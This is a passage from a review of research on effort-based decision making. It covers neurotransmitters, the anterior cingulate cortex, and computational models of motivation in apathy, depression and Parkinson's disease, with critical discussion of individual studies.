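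If φ is zero, effort doesn't affect learning. If it is positive, harder squeezes make people learn more from rewards and less from disappointments. The average φ in the placebo group was 0.95. With γ at 2, the value the researchers used in their simulations, α after a reward rises from 0.89 for a 5% squeeze to 0.92 for a 44% squeeze, while α after no reward falls from 0.88 to 0.83. So effort has a modest effect, somewhat larger for disappointments than for rewards.

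In the placebo group, this model fitted much better than one in which effort had no influence on learning; in the sulpiride group, the model without that influence fitted better. People on sulpiride also chose the better image about 4 percentage points less often than the placebo group, but they squeezed as hard in calibration and chose the harder image about as often. If blocking D2 receptors made effort count more heavily against reward, they should have chosen the harder image less often. With about 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in willingness.

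The finding that sulpiride removes the effect of effort on learning agrees well with Tanaka and colleagues' finding that monkeys learned more from rewards that followed high-effort actions. But the sulpiride result needs to be replicated. Jarvis and colleagues planned to test everyone on both the drug and the placebo, but used only the first session after they found that people changed their strategy in the second. Also, a model fitting best in one group but not in the other is weaker evidence of a drug effect than a direct comparison of φ between the groups would be.

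### Adenosine, serotonin and noradrenaline

Other chemical messengers also affect how much work animals and people will do, as Periche-Tomas and colleagues review. The clearest case in animals is adenosine, which works against dopamine in the striatum, where many neurons carry both D2 receptors and a type of adenosine receptor called A2A. Stimulating A2A receptors in the accumbens makes rats press less and eat more chow, much as dopamine depletion does. Blocking them restores pressing in rats given tetrabenazine or a D2 blocker, but blocking a different adenosine receptor, A1, does not. Caffeine, which blocks both types, also restored pressing after haloperidol. It is not yet clear whether such drugs would help people with low motivation.

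Antidepressants that raise serotonin have had opposite effects on effort in rats and people. In rats, they do not restore lever pressing after tetrabenazine, and some reduce pressing in untreated animals. But when 58 healthy people took either escitalopram or a placebo for eight weeks, those on escitalopram accepted more physical effort for money. In the fitted models, this was explained by a lower cost of effort, not a higher value of reward. A week of citalopram, a closely related drug, had a similar effect on mental effort. Treatment time may explain some of the difference between rats and people, since many of the rat studies tested a single dose. Some patients on these antidepressants nevertheless become apathetic.

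Noradrenaline seems more closely tied to producing effort than to choosing it. In monkeys, neurons that release noradrenaline become more active as the animal exerts itself. Clonidine, a drug that lowers noradrenaline, makes monkeys squeeze with less force without changing their sensitivity to reward. But clonidine also lowers dopamine in the frontal cortex, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of noradrenaline. In rats, atomoxetine, which raises noradrenaline, did not make the animals press a lever more times for food.

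## What the anterior cingulate cortex and its neighbours do

The nucleus accumbens receives signals from the frontal cortex as well as dopamine from the midbrain. The frontal region that researchers most often link to effort is the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Rats with ACC damage stop climbing a barrier for food, much as rats with too little dopamine do. In people, the ACC becomes more active when they consider or prepare for hard work. That activity could represent how much effort the work takes, how difficult the decision is or the drive to do the work. The rat experiments mostly suggest that the ACC helps an animal go through with an effort, while the human evidence is mixed.

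### Rats that stop climbing

*The role of rat medial frontal cortex in effort-based decision making*, an early study, tested rats in a T-maze with a larger reward behind a barrier in one arm and a smaller reward with no barrier in the other. The rats climbed the barrier on almost every trial. After the researchers used a toxin to kill cells in the medial frontal cortex, which includes the ACC and two neighbouring regions, the rats chose the smaller reward on almost every trial.

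To check that lesioned rats can still climb and remember where the larger reward is, experimenters put the same barrier in both arms. The larger reward then takes no extra effort, and lesioned rats mostly go back to choosing it. Later studies narrowed the critical area to the ACC itself. Lesioned rats will also climb a high barrier if the difference in reward is large enough, for example five pellets against one instead of four against two. So the damage seems to change how much work a reward is worth to the rats without stopping them from working.

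Rudebeck, Walton and colleagues (2006), in *Separate neural pathways process different decision costs*, compared effort with waiting. ACC lesions affected how much effort rats would invest for a reward but not how long they would wait for one. Lesions of the orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobes, affected waiting but not effort. These opposite results rule out the possibility that effort tasks are just more sensitive to any brain damage, and they suggest that rats handle the costs of effort and delay at least partly separately. The researchers add that the lesions may have impaired learning about what leads to what, rather than directly affecting how rats weigh costs.

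According to the Canadian Association for Neuroscience's *What you want versus how you get it*, people with damage to the upper (dorsal) ACC were worse than uninjured people at choosing between two actions with different values, but just as good at choosing between objects. The orbitofrontal cortex seems to matter for choices between objects. The study did not vary effort, but actions require effort and objects do not, which may be why the ACC matters for effort.

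### Turning in but not climbing

Holec, Pirot and Euston (2014), in *Not all effort is equal*, recorded the point at which lesioned rats give up. One arm of their maze had about 12 times as much chocolate-flavoured liquid as the other, at the top of a 36 cm wire-mesh wall. Before surgery, the nine rats in the lesion group climbed the wall on 86% of trials. On the first day of testing after surgery, they climbed it on 24%, compared with 82% for eight sham-operated rats.

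The maze closed off the other arm only when a rat got close to a reward, so a rat could turn into one arm and then change its mind. Holec and colleagues went back to the video and counted how often the rats turned towards the larger reward, whether or not they then climbed.

| First ten trials after surgery | Turned into the high-reward arm | Climbed the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Rats with ACC lesions | 71% | 7% |
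| Rats with sham operations | 89% | 83% |

Many of the lesioned rats put their paws on the mesh as if to start climbing and then backed away. Later in the session, they stopped entering the arm with the mesh and went straight to the easy arm.

At first, these rats picked the hard arm at the junction but gave up at the wall. An experimenter who recorded only which reward each rat ended up with would conclude that the rats chose the easy option, and would estimate a high discount rate. Holec and colleagues conclude that rats need the ACC to keep to an effortful course of action when they meet the obstacle, but not to choose it.

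The lesion may still have changed the decision. The rats had spent weeks learning to go to the high-reward arm, so they may have turned into it out of habit and weighed the climb against the reward only when they reached the wall. The lesion may also have affected the turn itself, since the difference in turning, 71% against 89%, narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

Even with the same wall in both arms, the lesioned rats chose the larger reward less often than the other rats. Holec and colleagues suspect that the lesioned rats had got used to going to the easy arm. When the experimenters later raised the wall every ten trials, the lesioned rats climbed slightly less overall, but their willingness to climb fell no faster than the other rats' as the wall got higher. By then the lesioned rats had practised for several days and may have learned to compensate.

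### Lifting weights and facing fear

Holec and colleagues also tested whether the ACC matters for other kinds of effort. In the weight-lifting task, rats had to push down a lever with a weight on its far end. When the weight was 20% of their body weight, both groups chose the heavier lever on more than 90% of trials.

The researchers then doubled the weight for a new group of rats, and only 12 of 20 could learn the task. Four of the six lesioned rats behaved like the controls. The other two kept failing to push the lever all the way down, which earned them nothing, and switched to the easy lever. A third group of 24 rats had never lifted weights before. As the weight increased, the lesioned and sham-operated rats in this group gave up at the same rate. This test is the most informative of the three because the weights clearly put the rats off and the groups were larger.

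For the fear test, the experimenters removed the walls and floor of the high-reward arm, leaving an exposed wire bridge. With the room lights on, sham-operated rats crossed it for the larger reward on 55% of trials and lesioned rats on 41%, but the difference was not reliable. Over the first session, however, the sham-operated rats began to cross more often, going from 32% of the first ten trials to 67% of the last ten, while the lesioned rats showed no such increase.

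The ACC therefore does not seem to be necessary for every decision about physical effort. Nobody has a good explanation for why it matters for climbing a wall but not for pressing a weight. Results for repeated lever presses are also mixed. Holec and colleagues cite one study in which rats with ACC lesions avoided a lever that required more presses, and another in which lesioned rats kept pressing as long as normal rats did when the requirement rose.

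A lesion is permanent, so a rat may learn to manage without the damaged region. To avoid this, González, Malvaez and colleagues (2025) gave cells in the ACC a light-sensitive protein that silences them when a laser is on (*A Common Stay-on-Goal Mechanism in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex*). Rats pressed a lever for sucrose pellets, and the number of presses required for each pellet kept rising. When the researchers silenced the ACC for up to two seconds as the rats collected each pellet, the rats pressed less and gave up sooner, but they collected their pellets as quickly as before.

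In another task, a tone signalled to rats that a pellet would definitely arrive after 30 seconds. Silencing the ACC during the tone made them check for the pellet less often, although they had no extra work to do. González and colleagues conclude that the ACC keeps an animal pursuing a valuable and certain reward.

This fits the behaviour of the rats that backed away from the wall, but it is harder to reconcile with the lever task. There, the laser was on only while the rats collected pellets, so their ACC was working normally while they pressed. Silencing it may instead have weakened what they learned from each pellet about whether the pressing was worthwhile.

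### The link with the accumbens

Damage to the ACC and loss of dopamine in the accumbens have similar effects, so the two regions may work together. Researchers have tested this with disconnection experiments, which rely on the two regions being connected mainly within each half of the brain. Destroying the ACC on the left and the accumbens on the right leaves neither half with a complete circuit, whereas destroying both regions on the left leaves the circuit on the right intact. Both procedures do the same amount of damage, so a difference in behaviour should come from the broken connection.

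In an experiment by Hauber and Sommer, rats with damage to the ACC on one side of the brain and the accumbens on the other made fewer effortful choices, while rats with both regions damaged on the same side did not. This is the main evidence that the ACC and accumbens need to communicate when rats weigh effort against reward.

Croxson, Walton and colleagues (2014) ran a similar experiment in *Unilateral medial frontal cortex lesions cause a cognitive decision-making deficit in rats*, and their result complicates this conclusion. They damaged the medial frontal cortex on one side and removed dopamine from either the accumbens or the midbrain, on the same side or the opposite one. Lesioned rats chose the barrier arm less than 20% of the time at the start of testing, compared with 72% for controls, whichever side the damage was on.

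In a second experiment, damage to the medial frontal cortex on one side was enough to change rats' choices. The effect was larger when the barrier was on the side of the maze opposite the damage. These rats showed no tendency to turn one way in two tests of movement, so clumsiness does not explain the result. Rats with one-sided damage to dopamine neurons in the midbrain tended to turn one way but made normal choices about effort.

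If damage on one side is enough, rats with both lesions on the same side should also be impaired, so they are no longer a good control. It is then unclear why Hauber and Sommer's same-side group did well. The two experiments are not exact repeats, because Croxson and colleagues also damaged the regions next to the ACC, and they removed dopamine from the accumbens instead of killing its cells. Their groups were small, with five to seven rats each in the first experiment. The ACC and accumbens probably do work together, but the disconnection result is weaker evidence for this than it first appeared.

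*Changing the motivation for mental work with temporal interference stimulation* reports a hint of the same link in people. Electrical currents aimed at the striatum also made activity in the striatum and the ACC rise and fall together more closely.

### Valuing mental and physical effort in the scanner

In their scanning study, Chong and colleagues tested whether the brain values rewards in the same areas when the work is mental and when it is physical. The 34 participants first practised the same letter-stream and grip tasks as the Oxford rowers. They earned a reward on over 80% of practice trials, with no reliable difference between the tasks.

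In the scanner, participants only made choices. For each kind of effort, they chose 75 times between a harder offer and the same baseline the rowers had, one credit for the easiest level. They expected to carry out ten of their choices from each task afterwards. Each offer stayed on the screen for three seconds, and participants learned which button meant which option only after another two to four seconds. The brain activity measured when an offer appeared therefore could not come from preparing to press a particular button.

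As a group, people accepted mental and physical offers equally often. The best-fitting model used a hyperbola for mental effort and a parabola for physical effort, with a separate discount rate (k) and β for each person on each task. However, people's two discount rates were only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.22 that could easily be due to chance in a group this size.

The researchers used the fitted curves to calculate what each offer was worth to each person. For example, if someone has a k of 1 for mental effort and 6 for gripping (invented values), an offer of eight credits for an effort of 0.8 is worth 8 / (1 + 1 × 0.8) = 4.4 credits if the work is mental and 8 − 6 × 0.8² = 4.2 if it is gripping. The baseline is worth one credit. The researchers then looked for brain areas where activity changed with the difference in value between the chosen option and the baseline.

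Four areas tracked this difference for both kinds of effort:

- the upper ACC and the cortex next to it, which human studies often report together as dACC/dmPFC
- part of the outer surface of the right frontal lobe
- the intraparietal sulcus, a groove towards the top and back of the brain
- the right anterior insula, a fold of cortex hidden beneath the side of the brain

The right amygdala, deep in the temporal lobe, tracked value only for mental effort, and no region tracked it only for physical effort. The amygdala result is less certain than the others because the researchers chose that region in advance and tested it with a more lenient threshold, rather than finding it in a search of the whole brain. They say it needs replicating.

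The ventral striatum, which includes the accumbens, did not track value in either task. Neither did the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower part of the inner surface of the frontal lobes. *Effort-based Cost-benefit valuation and the human brain* (2009), an earlier study of physical effort, had found that activity in the ventral striatum reflected reward discounted by effort. Chong and colleagues suggest that these regions respond to value mainly when the effort and the reward are about to follow, and their participants did no work in the scanner.

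In many of the areas that tracked value for both tasks, activity rose with the effort an offer required and fell with its reward. This is a strange way to signal how good an offer is, so researchers have looked for other explanations of what the ACC is doing.

### Cost, difficulty or drive

Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex might represent how much the required effort lowers the value of an offer. It might instead reflect how hard the choice is, or mobilise the person for the work they have decided to do. These explanations predict different levels of activity for the same offers.

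| Offer | If ACC signals effort cost | If ACC signals choice difficulty | If ACC energises action |
|---|---|---|---|
| large reward, light grip: an easy yes | low | low | low |
| moderate reward, hard grip: a toss-up | high | high | high if accepted |
| tiny reward, hard grip: an easy no | high | low | low |

Some studies of mental effort support the difficulty explanation, because ACC activity in them followed the difficulty of the choice and not the value of the offer. Chong and colleagues tested this explanation by looking for activity that followed response time, and for activity that was highest when the softmax rule put the probability of accepting close to 50%. Neither measure explained the shared activity. The response times are weak evidence, because people had at least five seconds to decide before they could respond. The softmax test is better, since it directly measures how close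 the two options were.

Clairis, Barakat and colleagues (2024), in *A neurometabolic mechanism involving dmPFC/dACC lactate in physical effort-based decision-making*, compared the explanations more directly. They scanned 63 people as they chose between easier and harder options, for gains or to avoid losses, and then did the work they had chosen. The physical work was holding a grip at 55% of maximum force for varying lengths of time. The mental work was giving a series of 2-back answers under time pressure.

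Clairis and colleagues analysed the effort people chose, the value of the chosen option and the time taken to decide together. Activity in the dACC/dmPFC rose with chosen effort and, separately, with decision time. It also tended to fall with value, but this narrowly missed significance. Decision difficulty therefore seems to explain only some of the activity. Activity also followed the effort people chose, not just the effort of the harder option. This supports the idea that the ACC energises action, because a pure cost signal should be just as high when a person turns down the hard option.

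Differences between people are harder to explain that way. If ACC activity drives people to act, those whose activity rises most steeply with effort should choose harder options more often. For physical effort, they chose them less often (the correlation between the steepness of the rise and the share of harder options chosen was −0.47). For mental effort there was no clear relationship. Clairis and colleagues suggest that the activity both energises the action and is itself a burden. Another possibility is that people who find a grip more unpleasant need more ACC activity to go through with it. The data fit both explanations.

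### Lactate and willingness to work

To investigate why ACC activity differs between people, Clairis and colleagues also used a scanner to measure lactate, which brain cells produce and can use as fuel. They measured it in the dACC/dmPFC and the anterior insula about two hours before the task. People with more lactate in the dACC/dmPFC chose the harder physical option less often (a correlation of −0.33) and had a higher fitted sensitivity to physical effort (0.32). Lactate in the insula showed no such relationship.

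For mental effort, the correlation between lactate and choices was −0.25, just short of significance. It did not differ reliably from the correlation for physical effort, so the study cannot show that lactate matters only for physical work.

The researchers propose that lactate in the blood raises lactate in the brain, which increases ACC activity during choices, and that this activity makes people less willing to work. Blood and dACC/dmPFC lactate correlated modestly (0.31). When the researchers controlled for ACC activity, the correlation between brain lactate and physical choices shrank from −0.33 to −0.18 and was no longer significant.

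But that pattern does not establish the order of events, since nobody changed anyone's lactate. Another trait, such as aerobic fitness, might affect lactate, brain activity and willingness to work. Blood lactate, where the proposed chain starts, was unrelated to how often people chose the harder option across the two tasks. A correlation of −0.33 also accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between people, so brain lactate is a weak predictor of any one person's choices.

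### Weighing up and getting ready

*Distinct roles of anterior cingulate and subcortical regions supporting effort evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment that separated learning about an effort from preparing for it. On each trial, one cue showed whether the reward would be high or low and whether the task would be easy or hard, and a second cue signalled participants to get ready. They then counted the words on the screen while ignoring their meaning, which is harder if the word "three" appears twice. In the 41 people analysed, the ACC did not respond reliably to reward or difficulty at the first cue. At the second, it was more active for a high reward than a low one, but only when the task was going to be hard.

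This fits the idea that the ACC energises action, and it agrees with earlier studies of people preparing for demanding tasks. The evidence is weaker than the contrast suggests, for three reasons:

- The effect at the second cue did not survive correction for the number of tests the researchers ran.
- They measured activity in a small sphere centred on a spot from an earlier study of preparation, so they were looking where a preparation effect was most likely.
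- Participants could not turn a task down, so they had little reason to weigh the effort against the reward at the first cue. The ACC might still do so when there is a real choice.

Recordings from rats also suggest that ACC activity depends on the stage of the task. Holec and colleagues describe a study in which ACC cells barely distinguished between the options while the rats were choosing, but clearly signalled the effort just before the rats made it. But they also cite recordings from a barrier task in which single ACC cells fired more for the arm with the better trade-off between food and climbing. The ACC probably does more than one job, and a scan that averages over many thousands of cells would mix the signals together.

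Overall, the idea that the ACC energises action explains more of the evidence than the idea that it tracks only cost or difficulty. It fits the rats that backed away from the wall and the finding that ACC activity follows the effort people choose. It fits least well with the people whose ACC responds strongly to effort but who avoid hard physical work.

### What scans cannot show

A scan can show that activity in a region rises and falls with the value of an offer, but not that the activity affects the choice. The region might be responding to a decision made elsewhere in the brain, or to the prospect of the work. To find out whether people need a region to make these choices, researchers have to change its activity or study people in whom it is damaged.

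Focused ultrasound can now reach deep parts of the human brain through the skull. *Non-invasive ultrasonic neuromodulation of the human nucleus accumbens impacts reward sensitivity* (2025) reports that ultrasound aimed at the accumbens changed how 26 people learned from rewards. In *Multi-focal ultrasound neuromodulation to the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex*, Clarke, Mugglestone and colleagues (2026) aimed ultrasound at the upper ACC in 32 people and found no overall change in how intense a painful cold stimulus felt. Neither study measured choices about effort, but the same method could test whether the human ACC is needed for them.

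Several scanning studies have linked the vmPFC to the value of a reward after allowing for effort, and there is also evidence from patients. Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024), in *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, tested 25 people with vmPFC damage, 15 with damage elsewhere in the brain and 40 with none. On each trial, participants chose between resting for one credit and squeezing a grip at 30% to 70% of their maximum force for two to ten credits. Half the offers earned credits for the participant and half for a stranger.

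The vmPFC patients accepted 81% of offers at the lowest effort and 63% at the highest, compared with 92% and 64% in the healthy group. Lockwood and colleagues describe the patients as less sensitive to effort, because their willingness fell less as the work got harder. But the patients accepted the hardest grips about as often as the healthy group and turned down light ones more often, so they were not more willing to work.

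Noisier choices would produce a similar pattern. In the softmax rule, a β 40% lower than the healthy group's would change acceptance rates of 92% and 64% to 81% and 59%, close to the patients' rates. But noisier choices would also make people respond less to reward size, and the groups did not differ reliably in that. Reduced sensitivity to effort is therefore the better explanation.

It is less clear that damage to the vmPFC in particular caused the change. The patients with damage elsewhere fell between the other two groups and did not differ reliably from either, so brain injury in general could be partly responsible. The evidence for an effect specific to vmPFC damage is stronger when the work benefits someone else. The vmPFC patients accepted fewer offers to work for the stranger than either comparison group, but were as willing as the others to work for themselves.

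When the rewards were for themselves, patients with vmPFC damage accepted about as many offers as healthy people did, and as a group they responded normally to larger rewards. Damage to some smaller parts of the vmPFC was linked to a weaker response to reward, which doesn't show in the group average. People can therefore make fairly normal choices about effort with a damaged vmPFC, even though activity there often follows the value of the options. This is why scans need support from other methods, since activity in a region doesn't show that people need it to weigh a reward against the effort of getting it.

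## How people differ: apathy, depression and day-to-day motivation

People without brain damage also differ widely in how much effort they will accept. Among the depressed and healthy adults in the study by Valton and colleagues, some accepted 40% of the offers and others all of them. Someone who often refuses may care little about the reward (low reward sensitivity), mind the effort a lot (high effort sensitivity), or tend to say no whatever the offer (low acceptance bias).

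People with apathy or depression accept fewer offers of reward for effort in most studies, but researchers disagree about why. The evidence for a lower general tendency to accept offers, whatever the reward and effort, is strongest in depression without Parkinson's disease. The evidence for lower sensitivity to the size of the reward is strongest in depression with Parkinson's disease. A person's overall willingness to work is fairly stable over a few weeks, and how motivated they feel on a given day changes it only modestly.

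### Why a count of refusals is not enough

A single formula can represent all three explanations:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bM − kE)))

The subjective value of the offer is bM − kE, where b is reward sensitivity and k is effort sensitivity. The new term, a, is the acceptance bias, which raises or lowers the log-odds of accepting by the same amount for every offer.

In this invented example, a reward is 3 or 12 apples and a grip needs 20% or 80% of maximum force. The first row describes a comparison person with a = 0.5, b = 0.3 and k = 4. Each other row changes one of these numbers.

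| | 3 apples, light grip | 12 apples, light grip | 3 apples, hard grip | 12 apples, hard grip | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison person | 65% | 96% | 14% | 71% | 62% |
| Low reward sensitivity (b = 0.1) | 50% | 71% | 8% | 18% | 37% |
| High effort sensitivity (k = 8) | 45% | 92% | 1% | 9% | 37% |
| Low acceptance bias (a = −1.1) | 27% | 85% | 3% | 33% | 37% |

The last three people all accept 37% of offers, but they differ in which ones they accept. The person with low reward sensitivity responds least to extra apples. The person with high effort sensitivity nearly always accepts a light grip for 12 apples but almost never a hard one. The person with a low acceptance bias refuses most of the small, easy offers that the others accept about half the time, but accepts the large, hard offer more often than they do.

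If a researcher fitted only k to these choices, the whole shortfall would look like a dislike of effort. The full formula has no separate β, so noisier choices lower both b and k. Acceptance bias also includes anything that makes a person refuse regardless of the terms, such as low confidence or wanting to go home. In Valton and colleagues' task, refusing an offer saved time, so wanting to finish early could lower a.

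### Apathy in Parkinson's disease

Le Heron and colleagues studied 39 people with Parkinson's disease, 21 of whom had apathy according to a standard interview, and 32 healthy people of similar age. The patients did the apple-gathering task both on and off their usual dopamine medication.

On medication, the apathetic patients accepted 10 percentage points fewer offers than the other patients and 15 points fewer than the healthy group. Medication raised acceptance by 6 points on average, although some patients accepted more offers without it.

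Apathy and medication affected responses to different offers. Apathetic patients mainly refused low rewards, especially when the grip was light, but accepted high rewards about as often as the other patients, even for hard grips. Medication mainly made patients more likely to accept high rewards for hard grips, whether or not they were apathetic.

Le Heron and colleagues conclude that small rewards do too little to motivate apathetic patients. They found no sign that these patients mind effort more than other patients do. After accepting an offer, apathetic patients squeezed as hard as the others and rated the grips as no more demanding. The required force affected their choices slightly less.

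The researchers analysed the choices with a regression and didn't fit the three parameters. Low reward sensitivity (a low b) doesn't obviously match the apathetic patients' choices. In the example above, a low b has its largest effect on the large, hard offer, lowering acceptance from 71% to 18%, but apathetic patients accepted such offers about as often as anyone else. The researchers also found no reliable difference between the patient groups in the overall effect of reward.

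A lower acceptance bias combined with a lower effort sensitivity fits better. With a = −0.7 and k = 2.5, the comparison person's four percentages become 43, 92, 14 and 71. The percentage for the small, easy offer falls the most, and those for both hard offers don't change. The fit is only rough, because the effects of reward and effort also depended on each other in the regression, and the formula leaves this out.

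Medication's effect looks like an increase in b. In the example, raising b from 0.1 to 0.3 increases acceptance of the large, hard offer from 18% to 71%, and acceptance of the two small offers by much less. This agrees with earlier evidence that dopamine acts mainly on the weight given to reward.

If apathy and low dopamine affect choices in different ways, more dopamine may not cure apathy. Le Heron and colleagues describe trial results so far as mixed. One dopamine drug, piribedil, reduced apathy in patients who had had deep brain stimulation, but another, rotigotine, had no significant benefit.

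### Depression with Parkinson's disease

In *Impaired reward sensitivity in Parkinson's depression is unresponsive to dopamine treatment*, Costello, Yamamori and colleagues (2025) gave a version of the same task to 62 people with Parkinson's disease (half of whom also had major depression), 34 people with depression alone and 29 healthy people. The three-parameter formula above performed best of the several models they compared.

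Reward sensitivity was lowest in the patients who had both conditions. It was 0.45 lower than in the non-depressed patients (95% interval 0.23 to 0.67), 0.40 lower than in the healthy group and 0.24 lower than in the people with depression alone. In a simpler regression, each extra unit of reward multiplied the odds of accepting an offer by a factor that was 1.73 times as large for the non-depressed patients as for the depressed ones.

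The groups did not differ reliably in acceptance bias or effort sensitivity, but the estimates for effort sensitivity were very imprecise. Costello and colleagues had predicted that depressed patients would be less sensitive to reward and more sensitive to effort, and their data can't rule out the greater sensitivity to effort.

Medication raised reward sensitivity by 0.29 in the patients without depression. In those with depression, the increase was 0.03, which was not reliable, and they accepted somewhat fewer offers on medication than off it. More of the depressed patients took antidepressants (13 of 31, compared with 2 of 31 without depression), but adjusting for this did not change the result.

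This seems at odds with Le Heron and colleagues' finding that medication helped apathetic and non-apathetic patients alike, because Le Heron's apathetic patients and Costello's depressed patients had similar symptoms. They scored 17 and 20 respectively on a standard depression questionnaire, and Costello's depressed patients were also more apathetic than the non-depressed ones. Costello and colleagues suggest that apathy and depression respond to dopamine through different mechanisms. Le Heron's smaller study may also have missed a weaker response in the apathetic patients.

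### Depression without Parkinson's disease

Many studies of depression include people on antidepressants, which can dull the brain's response to reward. Valton and colleagues therefore recruited only unmedicated people: 41 with current depression, 46 who had recovered, 36 healthy people with a depressed parent, sibling or child, and 57 healthy people with no family history of depression. They expected the depressed group to be less sensitive to reward and more sensitive to effort.

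The people with current or past depression had a lower acceptance bias than the people who had never been depressed, by 0.39 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the never-depressed group would have a higher bias than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 61% of the time, so the groups overlap heavily.

One limitation of the effort result is that only the squared effort term in Valton and colleagues' model could differ between the groups. The researchers fixed the linear effort term at the same value for everyone because the two terms were hard to tell apart.

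The recovered group was as reluctant to exert effort as the currently depressed group, which suggests that the low bias is more than a symptom of a current episode. It might be a trait that makes people vulnerable to depression, or a "scar" left by an earlier episode. The healthy relatives did not have a low bias, which counts against the vulnerability explanation. But they were about 26 on average, past the age when depression most often begins, so some of them may have been unusually resilient. Only a study that follows young people over time could settle this.

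Valton and colleagues suggest that a low bias might reflect low confidence in being able to do the task. Success rates were similar in all groups, so any such doubts would have been misplaced.

### Apathy, low pleasure and late body clocks

Mehrhof and Nord tested whether the same parameter varies in the general population. In their online clicking task, participants who refused a challenge waited and took a single point instead. Participants succeeded at nearly 99% of the challenges they accepted, so the risk of failure probably had little influence on their choices.

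People with more anhedonia or apathy had a lower acceptance bias, with fitted slopes of −0.11 for the main anhedonia questionnaire and −0.10 for the apathy questionnaire. Neither trait predicted sensitivity to reward or effort. Acceptance bias was also 0.11 lower in 56 people who met the criteria for current depression than in 56 others of similar age and gender, which matches Valton and colleagues' result.

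The depressed group also had a lower effort sensitivity, again by 0.11, so the effort level affected their choices less. The same combination best fits Le Heron's apathetic patients in the example above. This could be a coincidence, but two different tasks and two different groups seem to show a similar general reluctance that does not grow as the work gets harder.

Mehrhof and Nord then compared 102 people who naturally wake and sleep early with 95 who wake and sleep late. The late group's acceptance bias was 0.11 lower on average. Late types tested in the morning had a bias 0.12 lower than those tested in the evening, while time of day made no reliable difference to early types. Late types also responded more to differences in reward than early types did (0.27 higher), an increase not seen in people with apathy or anhedonia.

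The body-clock result is less secure than the one for apathy. The late group was much younger, averaging 36 years old against 52, and 16% met the criteria for current depression, compared with 3% of the early group. The researchers adjusted for age and gender, and the effect of body clock remained when they added anhedonia to the model. But across all 958 participants, a continuous score for being a morning or evening person did not predict acceptance bias, although the researchers had expected it to. They also tested each person only once, so the comparison between morning and evening is between different people.

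If the result holds, some of the low motivation that other studies find in patients could come from the time of day when researchers tested them. Late body clocks are more common among people with psychiatric disorders, and testing is often in the morning.

### Where the evidence conflicts

Other studies have linked differences in motivation to effort sensitivity. *Major depression symptom severity associations with willingness to exert effort* compared 52 people diagnosed with depression to 27 others and found no difference between the groups on any measure of willingness to work. But physical effort lowered the value of rewards more for people with more anhedonia or apathy, while mental effort lowered it less for people with more anxiety.

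*Apathy in older adults is associated with selective overweighting of effort* studied choices between everyday activities, using a model of how quickly people settle on one option. More apathetic people moved slightly faster towards choosing the less effortful activity, and apathy did not change the influence of reward. These findings are nearly the opposite of Le Heron and colleagues' conclusion, but the effect was small and its 95% interval included zero (−0.07 to 0.01).

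Differences between patients probably explain some of the disagreement. Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons and most depression does not, so depression need not affect the same parameter in people with and without Parkinson's. Valton and colleagues also review evidence that other conditions produce different patterns. Healthy volunteers became more sensitive to effort after researchers triggered inflammation in them, and people with treatment-resistant schizophrenia were both less willing to work overall and less sensitive to reward.

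Other disagreements look more like noise. In Valton and colleagues' pilot sample of 67 healthy people, low mood was associated with lower reward sensitivity (a correlation of −0.34), but in the never-depressed people of their main study it was associated with higher reward sensitivity (0.25). The researchers warn that neither result would survive correction for the number of tests they ran.

The formula may also be too simple. *Inefficient integration between effort and reward in anhedonia* reports that young adults with mild anhedonia responded less to reward and were worse at combining reward with effort. In the three-parameter formula, an extra apple adds the same amount to an offer's value no matter how hard the grip is. People who combine reward and effort differently would therefore appear to differ in one of the three parameters, and which one might depend on the offers the experimenter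 chose.

### Good days and bad days

All of these studies rely on the assumption that a session captures something lasting about the person. Hewitt, Norbury and colleagues (2025), in *Day-to-day fluctuations in motivation drive effort-based decision-making*, tested this assumption in healthy adults who took part on their own phones for 15 days. Participants rated their current motivation twice a day. On eight of the days, they also played a short game in which they chose between two routes, one with more coins and one that needed fewer rapid button presses. The analysis included 129 people.

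On days when people felt more motivated than usual, they chose more effort. When a person's motivation rose by one standard deviation, the average difference in effort between the routes they chose and those they rejected rose by 1.4 percentage points. More apathetic people chose less effort overall, and their choices depended more on how they felt that day. Happiness, tiredness and sleep quality did not predict choices once the researchers accounted for motivation.

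Hewitt and colleagues then fitted a model in which daily motivation could change reward sensitivity, effort sensitivity or both:

reward sensitivity today = the person's usual level + 0.19 × today's motivation

The estimated effect of motivation on reward sensitivity was 0.19, with a 90% interval of 0.06 to 0.32. The estimate for effort sensitivity was 0.29, but its interval ran from −0.23 to 0.81. The researchers conclude that motivation changes how much people value rewards and not how much they mind effort. The data support the claim about rewards better than the claim about effort, since the effect on effort sensitivity could be zero or larger than the effect on reward sensitivity.

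The first half also has a problem, because the model contains no acceptance bias. The harder route always offered the larger reward, so if motivation made people generally more willing to take it, the model could represent this only as higher reward sensitivity or lower effort sensitivity. The study's regression gives some evidence of such a general shift. Motivation increased hard choices most when the extra reward was smallest, whereas a higher weight on reward should matter most when the extra reward is large. If the model had included all three parameters, some of the effect might well have appeared as acceptance bias, as it did in the studies of depression.

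Hewitt and colleagues also argue that motivation changes reward sensitivity, not the other way round. Reward sensitivity was related to how motivated people had felt at the previous rating (0.10) but not reliably to how motivated they felt at the next one (0.04). The intervals around these two estimates overlap substantially, so this is only weak evidence about cause and effect. An experiment that raised or lowered people's motivation would be more convincing.

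Daily motivation affected choices only slightly. Motivation, apathy and their interaction explained about 4% of the variation in how much effort people chose. When the model also allowed each person their own average and their own response to motivation, it explained 80%. Most of the variation therefore came from lasting differences between people that the motivation and apathy ratings did not capture.

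### The same people four weeks later

In Hewitt and colleagues' study, the share of hard choices people made had a test–retest reliability of 0.78. Test–retest reliability is the agreement between two measurements of the same people, where 1 is perfect agreement.

In *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation*, Jaffré, Carrillo and colleagues (2026) tested 72 healthy people, asked them to come back four weeks later, and analysed the 67 who gave usable data. In preference tasks, people rated and chose between imagined rewards, punishments and efforts, such as getting a chocolate cookie or climbing five flights of stairs. In a grip task, people squeezed for imaginary sums between €0.01 and €20, and the harder they squeezed, the larger the share they won.

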